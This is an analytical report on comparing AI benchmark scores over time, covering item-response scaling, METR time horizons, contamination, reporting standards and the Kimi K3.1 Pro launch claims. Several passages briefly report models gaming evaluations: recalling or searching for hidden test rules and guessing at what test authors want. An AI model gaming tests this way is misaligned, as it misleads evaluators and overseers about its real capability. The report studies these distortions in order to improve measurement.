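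On GPQA-Diamond, the difficulty labels that question writers chose were only weakly related to the questions' estimated difficulty for models, so a new version matched to an old one by such labels may not be equally hard for models. Matching the average score isn't enough either. NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes this work, describes two task sets from BIG-Bench Hard that both have an average score of about 83%. On the one about small tables, models answer each question fairly consistently, but their scores vary a lot from question to question. On the one about whether arguments are logically valid, models answer each question less consistently, but their scores vary less from question to question.

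### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses the item-response idea to put many benchmarks on one scale. The reason, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, is that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, too soon for a long trend. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) treats each benchmark as if it were a single question:

score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

Epoch AI describes an index of 41 benchmarks that estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and discrimination. Results from models tested on several of the benchmarks establish how hard each one is. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that two models can therefore be placed on the same scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. The fitted curves can also be used to convert a model's ECI value into an expected score on a particular benchmark,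 which can then be compared with its actual score.

The units are arbitrary, because multiplying every capability and difficulty by ten and dividing every discrimination by ten would leave the predicted scores unchanged. Lewis notes that GPT-5's value was 2.7 on the original scale and is now 150. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, an independent extension, reports that the scale is fixed by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. The 20-point gap between them is therefore a convention, and a later gain of 10 points can be interpreted only relative to other differences on the scale, for example as half that gap.

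*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025), the paper behind the index, found that estimated capability rose linearly over time, although its model used no data on dates or computing power. Epoch AI has since found that the rise became steeper in 2024, around the time reasoning models arrived. It checked three other measures and found the same acceleration in a set of mathematics benchmarks and in time horizons, but not in WeirdML.

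Epoch AI cautions that the acceleration may not be general. The measures that show it are concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have explicitly targeted both fields, which suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check answers automatically. Progress may not have sped up on tasks where correctness is harder to check.

Ho and colleagues also warn about early models. On their scale, GPT-5's lead over GPT-4 may be double GPT-4's lead over GPT-3, although many people had found the earlier step more impressive. One explanation they give is that the estimates for early models are based on sparse data. Lewis points out that the current index starts in 2023, so it no longer includes that comparison.

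### How a link breaks

Contaminated shared tasks produce a false gain. Suppose two models of equal ability would each solve 60% of the shared tasks without having seen them. The shared tasks have been public for longer by the time the newer model trains, and it recalls 20% of them, so it scores 68% by the recall formula. It then solves 50% of the new tasks, which it hasn't seen. An analyst who assumes the shared tasks are uncontaminated will credit the newer model with 8 extra points of ability and estimate that the older one would solve about 42% of the new tasks, when it would actually solve 50%.

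Testers look for leaked tasks by checking whether any task shared between versions has become easier relative to the others. This can catch a few leaked tasks, but not a leak of the whole shared set, because then all the shared tasks get easier together. Private tasks that no developer has seen are a better safeguard.

Once a model is retired, it can no longer be run on a new benchmark version to link the two sets of scores. The models still available are mostly recent and strong, so their results give little evidence of how weak models would have scored on the new version. METR faced this problem with GPT-2 and GPT-3, and had to leave the earliest part of its trend on the old scale. A bridging run is easiest to make before the developer withdraws the old model.

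Sparse overlap makes a chain of joins unreliable even if each join is sound. If four joins in a row each have an independent error of 3 points, the error from the first version to the last is √4 × 3 = 6 points. If each join instead overstates newer models' scores by 2 points, the total bias is 8 points. Lewis reports that the ECI covers about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, and that a typical model is tested on fewer than half of the benchmarks.

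Anthropic has its own version of the index, which covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. It shares a formula and much of its public data with Epoch AI's index. But according to a profile of Epoch AI, few results connect Anthropic's internal data with the public data, so scores from the two indexes aren't directly comparable.

### What two reanalyses of METR's data found

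The same question about units applies to METR's time horizons. On METR's logarithmic chart, every tenfold increase in task length covers the same distance, and the method assumes that it also adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian tested that assumption in October 2026 on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems.

One analysis replaced the straight line between log task length and difficulty with a flexible curve shared by all the systems. The fitted curve was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for AI. Increasing a system's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

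The curve predicted results on unseen families of tasks better than the straight line on all 12 measures tested. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, roughly those of the GPT-4 era. For the strongest systems, the old and new fits are nearly the same. Nguyen and Fithian also found that repeated attempts at a task are much less informative than METR's basic model assumes. If attempts were independent, about 60% of sets of repeated attempts would be all successes or all failures, but the actual share is 83%.

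This mostly doesn't undermine METR's trend. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each system's ability directly, without converting it into minutes. When they rescaled these estimates to fit METR's chart, the two matched almost exactly (R² = 0.996). METR's chart therefore seems to show well how ability on this suite has grown, even where the horizons in minutes are inaccurate. The match doesn't validate the suite, because both sets of estimates come from the same runs. It also doesn't show that the relationship will stay nearly straight for tasks longer than 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian warn that later stretches may be flat or steep.

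ErnestScribbler published the other reanalysis on November 29, 2026. It keeps METR's approach but stops treating the human completion times as exactly known.

| Change to the human times | Effect on time horizons |
|---|---|
| Include the uncertainty in each time | Confidence intervals 14% wider |
| Take failed human attempts into account | Horizons 28–47% longer |
| Assume a systematic error as large as the spread between people | Horizons 2.3 times as long or as short |

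The variations all changed the doubling time by less than 10%, as expected if the errors multiply every model's horizon by a similar factor and so cancel out.

An error that depends on task length wouldn't cancel, and ErnestScribbler describes one that couldn't be tested with the available data. METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people. If those people were twice as fast as the ones who did the short tasks, the long tasks are really twice as long as recorded. Suppose the recorded horizon doubles three times in a year as it rises from the short tasks to the long ones. The real horizon would have doubled four times, so the doubling time would be three months instead of four.

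Random errors could have the opposite effect. METR points out that the longest estimates of task time are likely to be too high because they are the extremes of a noisy set. It simulated adding more noise and extrapolated back to zero noise. This suggested that correcting for the noise would shorten the best models' horizons by about 30%, though METR couldn't rule out any reduction from 0 to 60%. If only the newest model in a one-year trend needed a 30% reduction, a measured doubling time of 131 days would become 161 days.

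A stable doubling time in past data also doesn't guarantee a good forecast. Moss (2026) fitted four item-response models to METR's data in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*. The models fit about equally well and give similar estimates for the past, but their forecasts differ greatly.

### The objection that no scale has equal units

All the methods so far can rank models. Lewis argues that none of them can measure how much better one model is than another, because no scale of AI capability has equal units. A one-point gain on a benchmark or capability index could be a large advance in one part of the scale and a trivial one in another, unlike a degree Celsius, which for everyday purposes is the same amount of heat anywhere on its scale. Claims about the speed of progress, or about whether it is slowing or accelerating, depend on the size of the gains.

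The ECI uses an S-shaped curve to convert scores into capability. On that curve, a rise from 85% to 95% represents three times as large a gain in capability as a rise from 50% to 60%, while on a straight line the two gains are equal. Ho and colleagues tried both, and Lewis reports that the results were practically indistinguishable, with an R² of 0.864 for the curve and 0.868 for a straight line with limits at each end. The data therefore don't show which conversion is right.

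Lewis also suspects that the acceleration of 2024 is partly an effect of the tests. Many new benchmarks were released around that time, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are strong. In Lewis's analysis, benchmarks released since 2024 have about 1.5 times the average discrimination of older ones. METR's suite has a similar change, from a set of very short tasks to longer ones that may separate models more sharply. If so, the same distortion could affect both the index and the time horizon, and their agreement wouldn't be independent confirmation. Lewis calls this far from conclusive. The newer benchmarks may really discriminate better, in which case the statistical model has accounted for it correctly.

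Time horizons have a real zero and a familiar unit, but Lewis doubts that they measure capability in equal steps. METR estimated horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to the horizon, that one update would be a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. A logarithmic scale avoids this absurd result, but it turns exponential growth in horizons into linear growth in capability.

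Many useful claims don't need a scale of capability. "The length of software tasks that models complete with a 50% success rate doubles every four months" is a claim about tasks and hours. It requires a stable set of tasks and accurate human times, but it doesn't assume that each doubling is an equal step in ability. Claims about delay are safer still, because if open models reach the best closed models' score eight months later, the delay is eight months on any scale that ranks the models in the same order.

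Lewis accepts part of a second reply, agreeing that the scale has equal units if all the tasks have the same discrimination. In that case, a unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every task. But the scale measures success at answering the benchmark's questions, and nobody knows how that converts into general ability in mathematics or software engineering.

These replies support claims about named tasks much better than claims about AI capability as a whole. Claims of acceleration are the most vulnerable, because stretching the upper part of a scale can make a straight line bend upward, and compressing it can remove the bend. An analyst who reports a bend in a linked scale can at least refit the trend with another curve that matches the scores equally well. If the bend disappears, it was a result of the choice of curve.

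## What existing reporting standards ask for and what is reported

An analyst can link scores across versions only if each report identifies the benchmark version and the evaluation protocol. Standards agencies and AI institutes have published several guides to what evaluators should report, and researchers have proposed reporting forms. Nearly all of these guides and forms deal with one model's result at a time.

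### Which standards are binding

None of the guides is binding in itself. On January 30, 2026, NIST released a draft, NIST AI 800-2, on automated benchmark evaluations of language models. The comment period ended on March 31. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, adoption is voluntary, and the main audience is technical staff at organizations that evaluate AI, including developers.

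In July, a network of government AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union built on that draft. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, which still links to the draft text of NIST AI 800-2, is for third-party evaluators who run existing benchmarks. Canada's innovation ministry, a member of the network, addresses evaluators of every kind in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*

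The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is also voluntary, but companies can use it to comply with a binding law, the AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security covers the Act's extra duties for providers of the most advanced models. The Act presumes a model is in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. In a statement included in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting say they assumed only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties.

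Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that a provider may show compliance in some other way. The European Commission's enforcement powers apply from August 2, 2026. The duties apply to companies that provide models, so outside evaluators such as METR or Epoch AI have none under this chapter.

The next table compares what these documents ask for. It includes a second NIST draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (NIST AI 300-1; Amironesei and Dunietz, July 2026), which has templates for documenting datasets and models.

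| | Benchmark version | Evaluation protocol | Contamination | Earlier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | General advice to share evaluation details | Document the settings | Internet access as a route to the answers | Design the protocol for comparability |
| International network | A version number for every evaluation | Record all settings, the code version, the model version and the host | Consider the risk; keep questions or answers private | Support comparison across models, versions and time points |
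| Canadian note | Describe the dataset and when it was created | Model version, settings, prompts and grader | Hold back part of the test as a control | Give confidence intervals and signs of saturation |
| EU Code | Reproducible evaluations | State-of-the-art elicitation | Internal validity | Forecast the next risk tier |
| NIST AI 300-1 (draft) | A version identifier for datasets that outsiders can access | A field for methodology | No field for overlap between training and test data | No field for an earlier model's scores |

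### Version numbers and their limits

The network gives the most specific guidance on versions, recommending numbers such as v1.0.0, in which the first digit changes with a significant redesign, the second with additions or adjustments, and the third with bug fixes. An evaluator who follows this guidance can trace any score to the version of the evaluation that produced it.

However, the size of a change in version number doesn't show how much the scores moved. METR's correction of its curve-fitting mistake noticeably lowered recent models' time horizons, but it would count as a bug fix. Still, readers could have seen from a third digit that something had changed.

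ISED calls for evaluators to describe the dataset in as much detail as is safe, including when it was created. A reader couldn't tell from that date alone whether a SWE-bench Pro score was produced before or after Scale AI removed some of the benchmark's tests in February 2026.

NIST AI 300-1 requires a version identifier and release date for datasets that outsiders can access, but these are optional for private ones. The requirement applies only to organizations that choose to claim conformity. The exception for private data is unfortunate because maintainers change private test sets too, as METR did with its mostly private suite.

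The EU Code requires a version number, a date and an explanation for every change, but only for a company's own safety framework. Evaluations fall under a more general requirement, which according to the network is to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Nobody can reproduce an evaluation without knowing its version, so an evaluator would have to record the version to meet this requirement.

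### Comparable settings or the best settings

The network's protocol separates generating answers from grading them. Scoring criteria and graders should always be comparable between models. Prompts and reasoning settings can differ when the aim is to measure what each model can do, because testing a model with a prompt that doesn't suit it shows little about its ability.

This rule is sensible for estimating a model's ability, but for a trend, it doesn't require evaluators to put equal effort into each generation of models. If an evaluator spends a week improving the prompts for a new model and reuses the old model's first result, both scores can satisfy the rule, but the reported gain will still be too large. However, the network asks evaluators to record what they tried, what they changed and how each change affected the results. With those records, a reader could see that the effort was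 unequal.

The network also warns against tuning prompts on the tasks that produce the final score. As a rule of thumb, it suggests reserving 20 to 30% of a benchmark's tasks for that score. On a 500-task benchmark, this leaves 100 to 150 tasks, and the standard error of a 75% score rises from 1.9 points to between 3.5 and 4.3. Reserving tasks therefore protects against overfitting but makes small gains harder to detect. The reserved tasks are also, in effect, a separate version of the benchmark, so two evaluators who split it differently will report scores on different tasks under the same name.

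The network recommends checking for problems with a model's host by comparing early results on an exploratory set with the developer's published scores. This set may have only two to five tasks, which is enough to catch a model that returns only errors but not a moderate loss of quality. A model that should solve 80% of tasks but solves only 50% because of a faulty host would still get at least four out of five right about 19% of the time.

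The EU Code goes further toward evaluating models at their best settings. Its Appendix 3.2 requires elicitation that is at least state-of-the-art and matches both what potential misusers could achieve and how people will use the model. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' reporting against this clause and lists the elicitation methods the clause mentions, such as more computation at test time, scaffolds, tools, fine-tuning and better prompts.

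A regulator who wants to know whether a model is dangerous needs tests that use state-of-the-art elicitation, since a weak setup could hide the danger. But elicitation methods improve every year, so a company that follows the clause will test each new model with better methods than it used for the last one. The clause makes the estimate of each model's capability more accurate, but it can distort the measured rate of progress between models, because the trend will include the improvement in methods.

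### Contamination and uncertainty

According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, the NIST AI 800-2 draft treats internet access during a test as a route to contamination. The network's guide is broader, noting that systems trained on a benchmark's "contents or formats" may score higher than they would on unseen data. This covers both leaked items and training on the test task. But evaluators only have to consider the risk when they choose a benchmark. The advice to keep questions or answers private addresses leaks but not training on similar tasks.

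ISED proposes that evaluators measure contamination by withholding part of each benchmark and using scores on that part as a control for the public part. It says a large share may have to stay private, because developers can use published questions to generate similar training data. Evaluators are still debating how large that share should be.

Such a control is useful for a trend if the evaluator reports it for both generations. Suppose an older model scores 70% on the public tasks and 68% on the private ones, and its successor scores 82% and 72%. The gain is 12 points on the public tasks and 4 on the private ones. Without the older model's private score, a reader would see the successor's 10-point gap but couldn't tell whether the older model had the same gap. If it did, the public trend would be about right.

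ISED also asks for confidence intervals in almost every evaluation. In its example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% interval of 74% to 89%. This overlaps with the interval for a model that answers 87 correctly, so the difference between them may be due to chance.

The conclusion is right in this case, but checking whether intervals overlap is a poor general test. Scores of 83 and 93 on 100 questions also have overlapping intervals (74–89% and 86–97%), yet the 10-point difference is more than twice its standard error of 4.5 points. A reader who required separate intervals would miss some real gains. A paired comparison would detect more of them, but it requires results for each question.

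According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft recommends that evaluators "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results". It also describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. If an audit identifies which tasks are broken, outsiders could use item-level results to rescore two generations of models.

The Princeton researchers object that the draft concentrates on accuracy. They ran 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic more than 500 times in total and measured how consistently the models behaved, how well they performed when conditions changed and whether they could predict their own failures. Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability improved only slightly. A claim that agents have become much more capable may therefore be true of their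 average success rate but mislead a company that needs the same result every time. The researchers acknowledge that their study is preliminary and uses few benchmarks.

### Forms that researchers have proposed

*Language Model Developers Should Report Train-Test Overlap* (Andy Zhang, Kevin Klyman and colleagues, 2024) proposes the narrowest requirement, that developers who report results on a public test should also publish either their training data or statistics on how much of the test appears in that data. Nine of the 30 developers reviewed did so. Four had released their training data, and five had published overlap statistics and the method used to compute them.

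Statistics on the overlap between training and test data are comparable across models only if the method stays the same. OpenAI defined a match differently for GPT-3 and GPT-4, so a lower figure for GPT-4 could come from cleaner data or from the new definition.

Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025), in *EvalCards*, propose a short summary that a developer would publish with each model. It has fields for

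- the kinds of input and output tested, such as text or images;
- the languages tested;
- each ability, with its benchmark, metric, prompting method and score;
- safety tests;
- risk assessments by outsiders;
- the developer's footnotes.

The researchers filled in the sample cards themselves, using what the developers had published. The card for Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Base lists 11 capability benchmarks but omits the metric for six. It gives a benchmark's version only when the version is part of the name, as in "LiveCodeBench v5". The card has no field for contamination or for an earlier model's score, although a developer could put both in the footnotes.

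Angulo and colleagues fill one of these gaps with a contamination form, on which they ask for a reason whenever the answer is "unknown". If a developer completed the form for two model generations, readers could see if the developer had checked only one of them.

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluation Cards* that developers and evaluators have historically not adopted voluntary documentation forms widely, partly because filling in new forms duplicates work. Their system therefore compiles most of its records automatically from published sources.

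### The Evaluation Cards survey

Reuel and colleagues screened 748 papers on evaluation practice, kept 52, and extracted 730 recommendations from them. They used these to design a standard record, and interviewed evaluators, engineers and policy staff about it. The system fills the records from a shared database of test results, automatically generated descriptions of benchmarks, and catalogs of models. It covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results (the main text gives 101,955).

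Every score gets a path with up to five levels: the benchmark's family, the composite it belongs to, the benchmark itself, the subset of tasks, and the metric. For example, the path for "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" shows that the figure, reported by Artificial Analysis, is accuracy on a subset of MATH-500, which keeps a reader from comparing it with a score on all of MATH.

The system then checks each record for missing information and disagreements.

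| What the researchers checked | Result |
|---|---|
| Combinations of model, benchmark and metric that lack at least one basic setting | 96.5% of 50,461 |
| Maximum output length missing | 95.6% |
| Temperature missing | 93.9% |
| Plan and limits missing, for tests of agents | 100% |
| Median completeness of a benchmark's documentation | 10.7% |
| Pairs of model and benchmark with results from only one party | 98.2% of 49,865 |
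| Scores that differ by more than 5% where several organizations report the same metric | 94 of 181 |

Temperature controls how random a model's answers are. The plan and limits for an agent include how long it may run. These limits can change a score by many points, as the doubling of GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the new ExploitBench showed. Records of agent tests omit them entirely, which is the most worrying result for anyone who studies trends.

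The survey measures what the database contains, which can differ from what developers disclosed. If a developer explains its settings in a footnote and nobody enters them in the database, the survey counts them as missing. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark with results from both the developer and an outsider, the developers' records contained 0.0% of the basic settings and the outsiders' records contained 16.6%. Settings that were disclosed but never entered probably explain part of this contrast, the starkest in the study, because outsiders often use standard testing software whose logs a program can import directly.

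The low figure for benchmark documentation has a similar explanation. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching description, so the median benchmark had none and scored 10.7%, equivalent to three of the record's 28 fields. A benchmark with a thorough paper could still get this score if the system hadn't processed the paper.

These caveats make the survey weaker evidence about developers' honesty or care, but they matter less to an analyst comparing thousands of scores. A setting reported in a footnote on a company's website is of little use in a large comparison until somebody collects it.

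The requirement for basic settings is also easy to meet. For non-agent tests, a record passes if it includes the temperature and the maximum output length, even if it omits the prompt, the number of attempts and the benchmark version.

### Scores that cannot be compared

The last row of the table is the most direct evidence on whether published scores are comparable. Where several organizations reported the same metric for the same model and benchmark, their scores differed by more than the threshold in 51.9% of cases. Such differences were found in 7.2% of all model-benchmark pairs with results from more than one party.

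The larger figure is more relevant to comparability because it covers only cases where different organizations reported the same measurement. But it comes from 181 groups, a tiny part of the database, and organizations may be more likely to retest models whose scores seem surprising. The figure therefore doesn't show that half of all published scores are off by more than 5%.

Some of the differences may also be due to chance, because the threshold is the same for every benchmark and ignores sampling noise. For example, the system would flag the spread in Epoch AI's gpt-oss scores on GPQA-Diamond as a disagreement, although chance could explain it.

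Most results in the database come from only one evaluator, so nobody can tell whether another would get the same score. This is especially common with agent benchmarks, where 15.1% of results come only from developers, compared with 0.8% for safety benchmarks.

The survey can't show how often comparing two generations would mislead an analyst, because it identifies disagreements about the same model. Its path also has no level for the benchmark version. The system matches different names for the same model or benchmark, including names that contain a version, so it could combine results that should be separate. The researchers give "gpt-4" and "gpt-4-0613" as examples of names for one model. The second is a release from June 2023, and METR gives separate time horizons for two other releases of GPT-4.

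One field records whether a benchmark or model is still maintained or has a newer replacement, which would help with tracking versions. Developers fill it in voluntarily, and it was empty in every record surveyed.

### What leading developers disclose

Developers' own announcements contain more than the survey's figures suggest, but the information is uneven and often hard to find.

OpenAI's page for GPT-6 Astra discloses an index version, changed settings and a turn limit. Analysts need these details, but most of them are in footnotes. Several figures on the page changed within hours of publication, so a citation also needs the date of access. Google's launch of Gemini Ultra in 2023 had a similar weakness because the like-for-like scores were in the technical report, not in the headline comparison.

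Anthropic's memorization check for Claude Mythos Preview is unusual because it tests whether contamination affects the difference between models' scores, not just one model's score. It also repeats the comparison at every filter threshold, so the result depends less on an arbitrary cutoff.

Much of the evidence about Chinese developers comes from third parties, including the evidence that Kimi K3.1 Pro recalled hidden test rules. The metrics missing from the Qwen3-4B-Base card are a gap in Alibaba's own reporting, but that model is small and dates from 2025, so the card may not represent the company's current practice.

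These cases show that a developer can disclose the details of individual scores and still make those scores hard to compare. They don't support a ranking of the companies, because OpenAI and Anthropic publish long documents, which give outsiders more chances to find both good disclosures and inconsistencies.

### Rules for a result and rules for a trend

The network comes closest to a rule for trends with its principle that a protocol should support comparison "across models, versions, or time points". But its guide excludes interpreting results, which an evaluator needs to do to decide whether a difference between two scores is progress.

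For dangers divided into tiers of severity, the EU Code requires a company to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The company must justify the estimate, including its assumptions and uncertainties, and may give a range of dates or a probability distribution.

In effect, this clause can require a company to defend a capability trend. Suppose a company expects to reach the next tier when its models' time horizon is four times as long as now, which takes two doublings. METR's doubling time is 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024, both on the same benchmark version, so the next tier would be 262 or 178 days away. The company would have to justify its choice of doubling time, but the clause doesn't explicitly require it to name the benchmark version or show that the protocol stayed the same.

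According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company may also skip an independent outside evaluation under the Code if its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. Comparable benchmark performance is part of that judgment, but it is informative only if the benchmarks can still distinguish the two models. ARC-AGI-1, for example, no longer distinguishes Sol from Claude Opus 5.

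Complete documentation of both models wouldn't solve the problem either. A reader could accurately record every detail of OpenAI's ARC-AGI-3 comparison in an EvalCard for each model, or in NIST's template. But neither form has a field for the new model's score under the old protocol, which is needed to interpret the gain. ARC Prize supplied that score for the OpenAI comparison.

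## What a trend report should disclose

A reader needs nine things to check a trend, and ARC Prize's like-for-like score is one of them. Existing guides cover some of the others for evaluators who report a single score. No standard lists all nine, so the rows marked "synthesis" are based on distortions that researchers have measured.

| Disclosure | What a reader can check with it | Minimum | Better | Basis |
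|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version and date | Whether the tasks changed | Benchmark version and test date for every point | A changelog for each task | Existing guides |
| Training cutoff and task dates | Which models could have seen the tasks | Both dates, or "unknown" | Separate scores for tasks from before and after each cutoff | Synthesis |
| Contamination checks | Whether exposure differed between models | Method and result for each model, or "not checked" | The same check on every model, with adjusted scores | Researchers' proposals |
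| Faulty tasks and attainable maximum | Whether a ceiling flattened the trend | Results of any known audit | Scores on the sound tasks alone | Synthesis |
| Protocol and budget | Whether tools or spending improved along with the models | Settings for every point | Token counts and transcripts | Existing guides |
| Bridging runs | How far a change of version or protocol moved the scores | One model run both ways, or a gap in the line | Several models of different ability | Synthesis |
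| Models left out | Whether the selection tilts the trend | Names and reasons | The trend with and without doubtful models | Synthesis |
| Uncertainty of the slope | Whether chance could explain the trend | An interval for the gain or growth rate | Results with other start dates and curves | Synthesis |
| Corrections | Whether a quoted figure is still current | A dated log | The old figures, kept beside the new ones | Synthesis |

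An evaluator already has everything listed in the "minimum" column except the bridging run. An evaluator who can't afford that run can leave a gap in the trend line instead.

### Version numbers, dates and logs

A version number is most useful if it tells readers what to do with older scores. Terminal-Bench adopted such a scheme with version 4.0. When the first digit changes, the tasks, prompts or computing resources are different, so evaluators have to rerun their models. When the second changes, they can keep the old runs but have to regrade them. When only the third changes, the old scores still stand. METR's correction of its curve-fitting mistake changed the results without requiring new runs, so it would be closest to a second-digit change.

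Version 4.0 required reruns. The maintainers removed eight tasks, fixed 19 and gave agents a flat limit of eight hours per task. Two of the removed tasks had public solutions, and another two were so easy that all the latest models solved them in all five attempts. Dropping tasks that every model passes lowers all the scores, even though no model has become worse.

A model's training cutoff determines what a date-based contamination check can find. *PROBE* (2026), a study of coding agents that look for bugs, tests whether the agents favor bugs that maintainers fixed earlier or later. The test can reveal contamination only if a model's cutoff falls inside the period when the fixes appeared. Training on all the fixes, or on none, wouldn't make a model favor either group. Unless a report gives the cutoff, readers can't tell whether a negative result is evidence against contamination.

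A correction can change what a score means. In November 2025, Anthropic corrected its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which had wrongly said that the only ARC-AGI-1 data used to train the model was the public training set. The training data had also drawn on the public test set. The company replaced a chart of public test scores with scores on semi-private tasks that the model had not been trained on. Anyone who copied the first chart has scores on tasks that the model may have been trained on.

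Anthropic corrected the card for Claude Opus 4.6 by lowering one score by 0.1 points and changing every mention of "OSWorld" to "OSWorld-Verified". The second correction matters more for a trend, since the names refer to different versions of a benchmark.

METR also keeps a dated log, which lists three recent models without a time horizon: Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5. METR attributes the gaps to limited capacity and warns readers not to treat its results as a complete record of the most capable models. Such gaps can distort a trend if they're related to ability. They may be, because METR publishes only estimates it is confident in, and the strongest models are the hardest to estimate confidently.

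### A claim about Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI made a typical claim of improvement when it launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. It reported that the model scored 61.2% on Kimi Code Bench 3.0 Long-horizon, an internal benchmark of long coding tasks, compared with 55.95% for its predecessor, Kimi K3. The company also wrote that K3.1 Pro "achieves consistent gains in every domain".

Some of the details are in footnotes. According to the summary in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot ran Kimi at maximum reasoning effort, mostly in Anthropic's Claude Code, and the launch post has no information on training data.

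| Disclosure | Public information | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Version and date | Version 3.0 for both models | Test dates |
| Training cutoff and task dates | No information on training data | Both cutoffs and the dates of the tasks |
| Contamination checks | Outsiders' checks on other benchmarks | A check on this benchmark for both models |
| Faulty tasks and attainable maximum | None | An audit of the tasks |
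| Protocol and budget | Maximum effort, mostly Claude Code | K3's settings and both models' costs |
| Bridging runs | K3's score on version 3.0 | A second K3 run, if its scaffold was different |
| Models left out | K3 is the only predecessor compared | Scores for earlier models such as Kimi K2.6 |
| Uncertainty of the slope | None | Number of tasks and attempts, and an interval |
| Corrections | None | A dated log |

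Moonshot had launched K3 with results on version 2.0 of the benchmark, but its comparison rightly uses version 3.0 for both models, so a change of version can't explain the gain.

Chance might explain the 5.25-point gap. If each model tried each task once, the gap would be significant at the 95% level only with at least about 340 tasks if results are compared task by task, or about 670 if only overall scores are compared. Long coding tasks are expensive to build, so the benchmark may well have fewer. Repeated attempts at each task would lower these numbers somewhat.

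The evidence on contamination comes from a different benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0, on which *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* found much more recall of hidden test rules in K3.1 Pro than in K3. An internal benchmark is much less likely to leak through the web, but only Moonshot can check whether it overlaps with the training data, because Moonshot controls both.

K3's score may be inflated too. LatchBio read K3's 2,544 runs on biology tasks and found that the model spent much of its effort guessing what the test's author wanted. If this habit raised both models' scores equally, the difference between them would not change.

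The evidence supports a claim like this:

In Moonshot AI's own tests on version 3.0 of its internal benchmark for long coding tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 61.2% and Kimi K3 scored 55.95%. Without a margin of error, the settings used to test K3, and a contamination check on both models, readers can't treat the 5-point difference as an estimate of how much coding ability improved.

"Every domain" would have to become "every benchmark on which we compared the two models", followed by a list of those benchmarks. Maier points out that many of the reported gains are on Moonshot's own benchmarks, so outsiders could verify only part of the list.

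It would be just as wrong to conclude that K3.1 Pro is no better than K3. SemiAnalysis lists K3's score on the coding benchmark DeepSWE as 67.5%, and K3.1 Pro scored 68.0%, but K3's score is for the original tasks and K3.1 Pro's is for altered ones.

### Marking breaks on a chart

A trend line through the two models' Terminal-Bench scores would be badly misleading. SemiAnalysis gives K3 88.3% on version 2.1 in Moonshot's own scaffold, Kimi Code. K3.1 Pro's score is 65.7% on version 4.0, probably in Claude Code. The line would show a drop of 22.6 percentage points from K3 to its improved successor.

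A chart can keep the scores apart and show what readers know about contamination:

```
Score
 90% |   [?] K3: 88.3%           :
     |                           :
 80% |                           :
     |                           :
 70% |                           :
     |                           :   [!] K3.1 Pro: 65.7%
 60% |                           :
     +---------------------------:---------------------------
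         Terminal-Bench 2.1      :   Terminal-Bench 4.0
         Kimi Code               :   Claude Code (probably)

 [!] signs of recall    [0] checked, no signs    [?] unknown
```

No line crosses the break. Running K3 on version 4.0 under K3.1 Pro's protocol would add a second point to the right-hand side, and the designer could then draw a line between the two models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes K3 attempting 63 tasks of version 4.0 in the search for hidden rules, so part of this run may already exist, and the pass rate on those tasks would be a start.

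The chart needs separate symbols for "checked, no signs" and "unknown". Otherwise, a developer that checks its model and finds signs of contamination looks worse than one that never checked. Symbols are also easier to tell apart than colors in a black-and-white copy. If there is an adjusted score, the designer can plot it below the reported one and join the two with a vertical bar to show how much the adjustment affects the slope.

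A trend line also needs a break where the scoring method changes. On ProgramBench, in which a model rebuilds a program from its behavior, K3's published 77.8% is the share of hidden tests passed. According to Maier, Moonshot reported K3.1 Pro's result against a pass/fail threshold that it chose itself. The two percentages come from the same benchmark but measure different things.

### Secrecy, cost and withdrawn models

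A trend report should include the result of a contamination check, which developers can publish without revealing much about their confidential training data. Anthropic's footnote to Claude Opus 4.7 comes close to what is needed. It reports that the model's margin over Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench tests holds after excluding problems with signs of memorization. The blogger ddxgz reasonably complains that Anthropic didn't publish the adjusted score or identify the flagged problems. The list of problems might reveal something about the company's sources, but both models' adjusted scores and the number of excluded problems would reveal very little and would let readers check the margin themselves.

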